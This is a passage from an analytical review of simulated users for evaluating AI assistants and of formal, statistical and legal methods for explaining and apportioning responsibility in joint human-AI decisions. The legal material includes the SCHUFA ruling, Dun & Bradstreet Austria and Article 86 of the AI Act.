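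A simulator that resembles people more closely may predict outcomes less accurately. Kantharuban and Mueller compared several simulation methods in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The method that scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour was off by 34 points when predicting the real success rate. The same model with no invented personality was off by 21 points, and their own method, which learns from real conversations, was off by 12. With a smaller Llama model, however, the version without a personality was the most accurate.

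Choosing a simulator by how realistic it seems can be risky. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for example, selected Claude Sonnet 5 this way, after five experts rated the realism of six candidates.

Kantharuban and Mueller also tried to reproduce specific individuals. They built a profile from each person's completed conversation and had the simulator attempt the same task. The best score for matching the person's success or failure was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Forecasting the result before the person had used the agent would be harder.

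### The case for simulation

Simulation can be useful without predicting exact success rates. If a simulated user makes every design look 10 points better than it is, the simulation still ranks the designs correctly. Developers can then discard the weak ones before testing the rest with people.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, provide the best evidence that computer models can stand in for people. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine AI assistants on mathematics problems or documents, and compared people's ratings of the assistants with ratings from simulated conversations. The rank correlation was 0.77 for mathematics and 0.70 for documents, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

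Those correlations probably overstate how well the method would work for a new design. Dou and colleagues gave the simulators profiles taken from the same conversations whose ratings they wanted to predict. Without the profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. The rankings also covered combinations of assistant and task type, so some of the agreement could arise because hard problems go badly with any assistant.

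Tests with simulated users can rank designs wrongly when the designs differ in how they handle difficult users. Suppose one medical chatbot asks about missing symptoms and another answers at once. A simulated patient who lists every symptom in the first message would hide the first chatbot's advantage. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend comparing many designs by simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

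Simulation can also produce situations that would take years to collect. *VeriSim* (2026) describes simulated patients whose communication problems the tester can adjust. The score of one general-purpose model, Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from 84.5 to 69.2 when these problems were added. Like a hazard analysis, such a test can reveal a weakness without showing how common it is.

### What better simulators could fix

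More human data could reduce simulated users' excessive politeness, uniform behaviour and poor coverage of some dialects. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training the same small AI assistant with different simulated users. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a role-playing model did no better than the untrained version, winning 51% of comparisons. The one trained with a simulator that was itself trained on real users' messages won 58%.

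The first assistant had improved with its own simulated partner but not with real users. A developer who tested it only with that partner would have missed the problem, but a test with a different simulator revealed it, because the assistant's scores dropped sharply.

Other errors would remain even if a simulator reproduced past behaviour perfectly. People with the same task and the same AI often get different results. In Dou and colleagues' data, 34 pairs of people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, and in 35% of pairs only one of them reached the right answer. A simulator could learn how often this happens but still be unable to predict which person will succeed. It also can't use information that only the person has, such as a content moderator's knowledge of a local insult.

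The people who supply the data may behave differently in real use too. Participants who imagine a severe headache don't have the pain or fear of someone who has one, and a simulator trained on their conversations would reproduce this difference.

Changes after deployment are harder to handle because records of them don't exist yet. Suh and colleagues trained their simulator on conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when people were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users of a later system may write shorter requests, check fewer answers or trust it with tasks they would once have done themselves. In the Marvin game, people needed time to learn where the updated AI made mistakes, and records from before the update contained no examples of that relearning.

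An instance-based model includes a rule for how new experience changes reliance, so it could forecast the relearning. To test that forecast, researchers would need records of the same people before and after an update. Most of the simulated-user studies described here cover single sessions, so they can't provide those records.

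## Formal and legal methods for explaining a combined decision

A simulated radiologist may help a hospital forecast how often its staff will follow a classifier, but a woman the hospital has already recalled wants to know why she was recalled. Her radiologist's account is a poor guide, since people often can't report how a machine's advice affected them. Formal and legal methods explain the decision, or divide responsibility for it, without relying on that account.

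### How much the person can change

One method looks at how the designers connected the person to the machine. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different outputs. The power to stop the program without any output does not count.

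| Arrangement | The person's part | Term in computation theory | Example with a route planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | Lets the program finish or stops it | Total function: the program determines the output alone | The driver accepts or ignores a single route |
| Endpoint action | Answers one real query, and the answer is the output | Many-one reduction | The driver picks one of several routes |
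| Involved interaction | Answers real queries repeatedly, with no limit fixed in advance | Turing reduction | The planner asks about the purpose and timing of the trip, and may end up suggesting a train |

A reduction solves one problem by using answers to another. A many-one reduction makes one query and returns the answer unchanged, while a Turing reduction can make many queries and compute between them.

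This classification can reveal when a person's involvement has no effect on the decision. If a program asks a reviewer for an opinion and then discards it, the request is not a real query. But the theory doesn't account for human limits. Chiodo and colleagues point out that asking 20 yes-or-no questions in a row is computationally equivalent to offering a single choice among 2²⁰ (more than a million) options.

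The classes are also hard to apply. Chiodo and colleagues concede that it is much easier to show that a person is in the loop than how much the person will do. They class the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as trivial monitoring, but its safety driver could brake and steer, which would change the car's path and not just stop a program. Even the power to stop a machine is not trivial in practice if the machine is a car or a weapon.

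### A list of ways to fail

Chiodo and colleagues add a list of failure modes in five categories. They apply it to the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, where the alarm system relied on people to check each alert and used no AI.

| Category | Examples from the list | At Notre-Dame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI components | Unexpected inputs, harmful self-adaptation | None, since the detector raised the alarm |
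| Process and workflow | Too little time, power or support | A guard had to climb for six minutes to check the attic, and the manager did not answer at first |
| Human-machine interface | Incomplete outputs, poor training | The alert did not give the exact location, and the guard climbed to the wrong attic |
| Human component | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | The employee on duty, in his third day on the job, called his manager instead of the fire brigade |
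| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or expectations | French alarms do not alert the fire brigade automatically |

More than 30 minutes passed between the first alert and the call to the fire brigade. The list discourages investigators from ending their search for causes at the lost guard. However, it does not show which of these failures mattered most, because that depends on what would have happened without each one.

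### Whether responsibility and explainability trade off

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. More real queries to the person give them more influence and more chances to catch the machine's errors. But each query also adds branches to the computation, which makes the result harder to predict. Ten yes-or-no queries, for example, allow up to 1,024 paths. They hold that predicting what will happen is the same as explaining what has happened, so the result also becomes harder to explain. Investigators then can't tell whose contribution caused a failure, and nobody is clearly responsible.

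Chiodo and colleagues are right that logs may not be enough to explain a combined decision, but the obstacle is the person's unknown responses, not the number of possible paths. The number of paths matters for prediction, which is a different problem from explanation. There may be 1,024 possible paths before the decision, but afterwards a log shows which one the system took. An oracle machine is deterministic apart from the oracle's answers, so an investigator with the log could rerun the program, change one answer and see what the program would have done next. The difficulty begins at the next query, because nobody knows how the person would have answered a question they never saw.

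Their argument also doesn't establish the trade-off they name, because explanation and responsibility both suffer if nobody can explain what each party contributed. It does support a trade-off between the person's influence and how easily that influence can be traced.

### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test of a causal explanation, which asks what would have changed the decision, has two parts when a person and a machine decide together:

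1. Change the machine's advice and hold the person fixed.
2. Hold the advice fixed and change the person's own judgement, or replace the person.

Holding the person fixed means keeping the same radiologist, with the same training and workload, but letting the radiologist's final answer change. If the answer were fixed too, the advice could never have an effect.

The test gives an odd result when either the person or the machine alone would have been enough to produce the decision. Suppose a radiologist recalls a woman if the classifier marks her scan or if the scan looks suspicious to the radiologist without the mark.

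| | Classifier marks the scan | Classifier does not mark it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist finds it suspicious | Recall | Recall |
| Radiologist does not | Recall | No recall |

Suppose the top left cell is what happened. The radiologist would still have recalled her without the mark, and the mark would still have led to a recall if the scan had not looked suspicious. Neither made the difference alone, but changing both would have prevented the recall, so something clearly caused it.

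A graded version of the test handles this case. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe an existing measure that gives each party a responsibility of

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's action would make a difference. In the example, removing the mark would make the radiologist's judgement decisive, so N is 1 and the radiologist's responsibility is 1/2. The same reasoning gives the classifier 1/2.

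These numbers measure how close each party came to being decisive, and they need not add up to 1. If the hospital recalled patients only when both the radiologist and the classifier found something, each would be decisive and would score 1. A court therefore could not use the numbers directly as shares of the blame when dividing damages.

It also requires the investigator to know how the radiologist would have responded in all four cells, but in a real case they observe only one.

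### What randomised advice can show

Randomising the advice, as Anthropic did in its trial with analysts, gives average values for the missing cells. For example, a hospital could show the classifier's mark on a random half of the scans the classifier has flagged.

Suppose radiologists recall 30% of the women when they see the mark and 18% when they don't. The mark then raises the recall rate by 12 percentage points. With enough scans, the hospital could estimate this effect precisely without asking any radiologist for their reasons.

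For an individual woman whom a radiologist recalled after seeing the mark, the chance that the mark made the difference could be anywhere from about 40% to 100%. Among 100 women like her, the radiologists recalled 30, and they would have recalled about 18 without the marks. If those 18 are all among the 30, the mark made the difference for the other 12, or 40% of the women recalled. But a mark can also distract the radiologist from another finding on the scan, so some of the 18 may not be among the 30. In the extreme case, none of them are, and the mark made the difference for all 30.

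The probability that this woman's recall depended on the mark is therefore somewhere between 40% and 100%. A larger trial would not narrow that range. The hospital could settle on 40% by assuming that a mark never prevents a recall, but the trial can't confirm the assumption. A civil court that asks whether the recall more likely than not depended on the mark could not decide from this range alone, because it includes values on both sides of 50%.

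Randomised advice also misses cases with two sufficient causes. If the radiologist would have recalled the woman anyway, hiding the mark changes nothing, so the trial would show no influence from the mark. For the second part of the counterfactual test, a hospital could assign marked scans to radiologists at random, as the duty rota assigned bail cases to judges. The results would show how much the decision depends on who reads the scan, but again only across many cases.

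### A numerical measure of responsibility

Courts sometimes divide liability even when they can't identify the cause. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords considered workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the Lords held each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma later that year and made each responsible employer liable for the full amount. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might divide liability in a similar way when a person and an AI fail together. But a judge can measure asbestos exposure in years, and there is no obvious way to measure how much a radiologist and an AI's mark on a scan each contributed to an error.

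Douer and Meyer offer a candidate based on information theory. Let Y be the machine's classification and Z the final decision. Then

human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the decision once someone knows the machine's output. The person's responsibility is 0 if that output determines the decision and 1 if the decision is unrelated to it.

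In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the measure with 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of short, intact items or a group of longer, defective ones. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict. The students received feedback after every decision.

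In one example, a weak inspector who can judge 69% of items correctly works with a machine that judges 87% correctly. Under the experiment's scoring rules, an ideal inspector with this ability would follow about 98.1% of red lights and 98.7% of green ones. The uncertainty about the decision is 0.983 bits before anyone sees the light and 0.115 bits afterwards, so the inspector's responsibility is 0.115/0.983, or 12%.

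| Inspector | Machine | Responsibility predicted for an ideal inspector | Average measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (69%) | Weak (69%) | 69% | 77% |
| Weak (69%) | Strong (87%) | 12% | 46% |
| Strong (87%) | Weak (69%) | 87% | 85% |
| Strong (87%) | Strong (87%) | 47% | 60% |

The prediction was least accurate for weak inspectors with a strong machine. They gave the light too little weight, so they contributed more to the decisions than an ideal inspector would have, and their decisions were less accurate. A higher responsibility score is therefore not a sign of better oversight.

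Across two experiments, the students' ratings of their own responsibility correlated strongly with the model's predictions. This seems to conflict with the Anthropic trial, where few analysts mentioned the agent's influence. But influence was easy to notice in the students' task, because the machine showed them a coloured light rather than an argument they could adopt as their own. Most of the questions also asked how much the students had relied on the machine, which isn't quite the same as how responsible they felt for the result.

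The measure can also separate formal authority from actual contribution. Douer and Meyer model a weapon whose operator always makes the final decision, a role that goes beyond trivial monitoring. When the machine's ability to tell targets from other objects is more than twice the operator's, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, provided both use the same values for the possible outcomes. In the model, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or actively cancel it.

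However, the formula is seriously flawed as a measure of cause because it reflects only how closely the decisions follow the machine's output. A radiologist who ignored the classifier and tossed a coin would score 100%, while an excellent radiologist who also ignored it but always reached the same correct answer as the classifier would score 0%. Douer and Meyer avoid the second problem in their weapon example by assuming that the operator and the machine make independent errors, but overlap and shared errors are common in practice. The basic model also assumes that the system does not change over time, which rules out feedback loops. Like the randomised trial, the formula gives an average over many decisions, so it cannot identify the cause of a single decision.

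### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers ask instead whether a system responds to human reasons. The phrase "meaningful human control" began in debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will and moral responsibility.

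- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

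The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates both the tracking and tracing conditions. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading, so it tracked neither the plane's actual angle nor anyone's reason for wanting a safe flight. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, so anyone who met the tracing condition would probably have been at Boeing, not in the cockpit.

Tracking resembles the counterfactual test, since both depend on whether the system would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. It doesn't require a person to watch the machine. A driverless car could satisfy both conditions with nobody inside if it reliably gave way to pedestrians and the engineers who built it understood its limits. A car with an attentive driver could still fail if the driver had no time to act.

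The main difficulty is deciding which reasons count. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) finds an ambiguity in existing accounts and tries to resolve it. In a partly automated car, the driver may want to arrive quickly, the manufacturer may want few interruptions, and a pedestrian wants the car to slow down. The car can't track all of these, and tracking only the driver's wishes could make it more dangerous. Designers also need something more specific than "moral reasons" to build or test. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use a model of control from traffic psychology to try to turn tracking into design requirements for cars with modes such as Tesla's Autopilot.

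A different objection to tracing is that one suitable person is enough to satisfy it. A company could train an employee, obtain their signature and hold them responsible after an accident, even if they contributed as little as the ideal inspector's 12%. The condition is meant to prevent cases where nobody is responsible. It protects less well against blaming the nearest person, and it does not identify what caused a particular decision.

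### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so European courts have had to decide whose decision a combined decision is. The SCHUFA ruling treated the production of a credit score as an automated decision. The case arose after a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

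The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed. It held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, and concluded that the score played a "determining role".

The CJEU reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap. The agency would not have to explain the score, because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

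The court's reasoning depended on how strongly the outcome followed the score. The ruling might therefore cover a bank whose staff read the whole file but still refused almost every applicant with a low score. Chiodo and colleagues instead describe the ruling as depending on the fact that a reviewer at the lender considered only the score.

The court gave no numerical threshold. The tool in the Polish job centres, where officials almost never changed a profile, seems clearly to have played a determining role, unlike a tool whose strict recommendations a judge rejects half the time. Most systems fall between these two. As with the police tool in Durham, frequent agreement with the score does not prove that it caused the refusals. But as a legal test, agreement has an advantage over asking whether the score made the difference in one case, because it can still apply when the score and the bank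 employee's own view were each enough for a refusal.

One reason staff so often follow a score is that it is hard to check. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, written for the research lab of France's data protection authority, Barot (2024) writes that judging a numerical score usually means repeating the reasoning behind it, which the reviewer can't do. Barot concludes that the organisation using the system and its designer must share responsibility for the decision.

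### What the explanation must contain

In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment did not adequately explain it. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how.

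The CJEU suggests telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer missed payment. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. National law cannot contain a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

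This is a counterfactual explanation. Like any audit of an algorithm alone, it covers the score but not what a bank employee then does with it.

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closer to covering the combined decision, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

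Annex III covers credit scoring, hiring and decisions on public benefits, but it omits most medical devices. So the woman recalled after a mammogram would probably have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the classifier's role, even though the classifier is high-risk under the same law.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text, shows that the 2026 amendments left the wording of Article 86 unchanged. They also did not postpone the article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A claimant could reply that lawmakers postponed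 other provisions by name but not Article 86.

It is also unclear what counts as explaining the system's "role". A bank could truthfully reply that an employee saw the score before deciding. That describes the procedure but doesn't tell the applicant whether the score changed the decision. The bank could give a better explanation if it had randomly withheld scores in some earlier cases and measured the effect, but Article 86 does not require it to collect such evidence.
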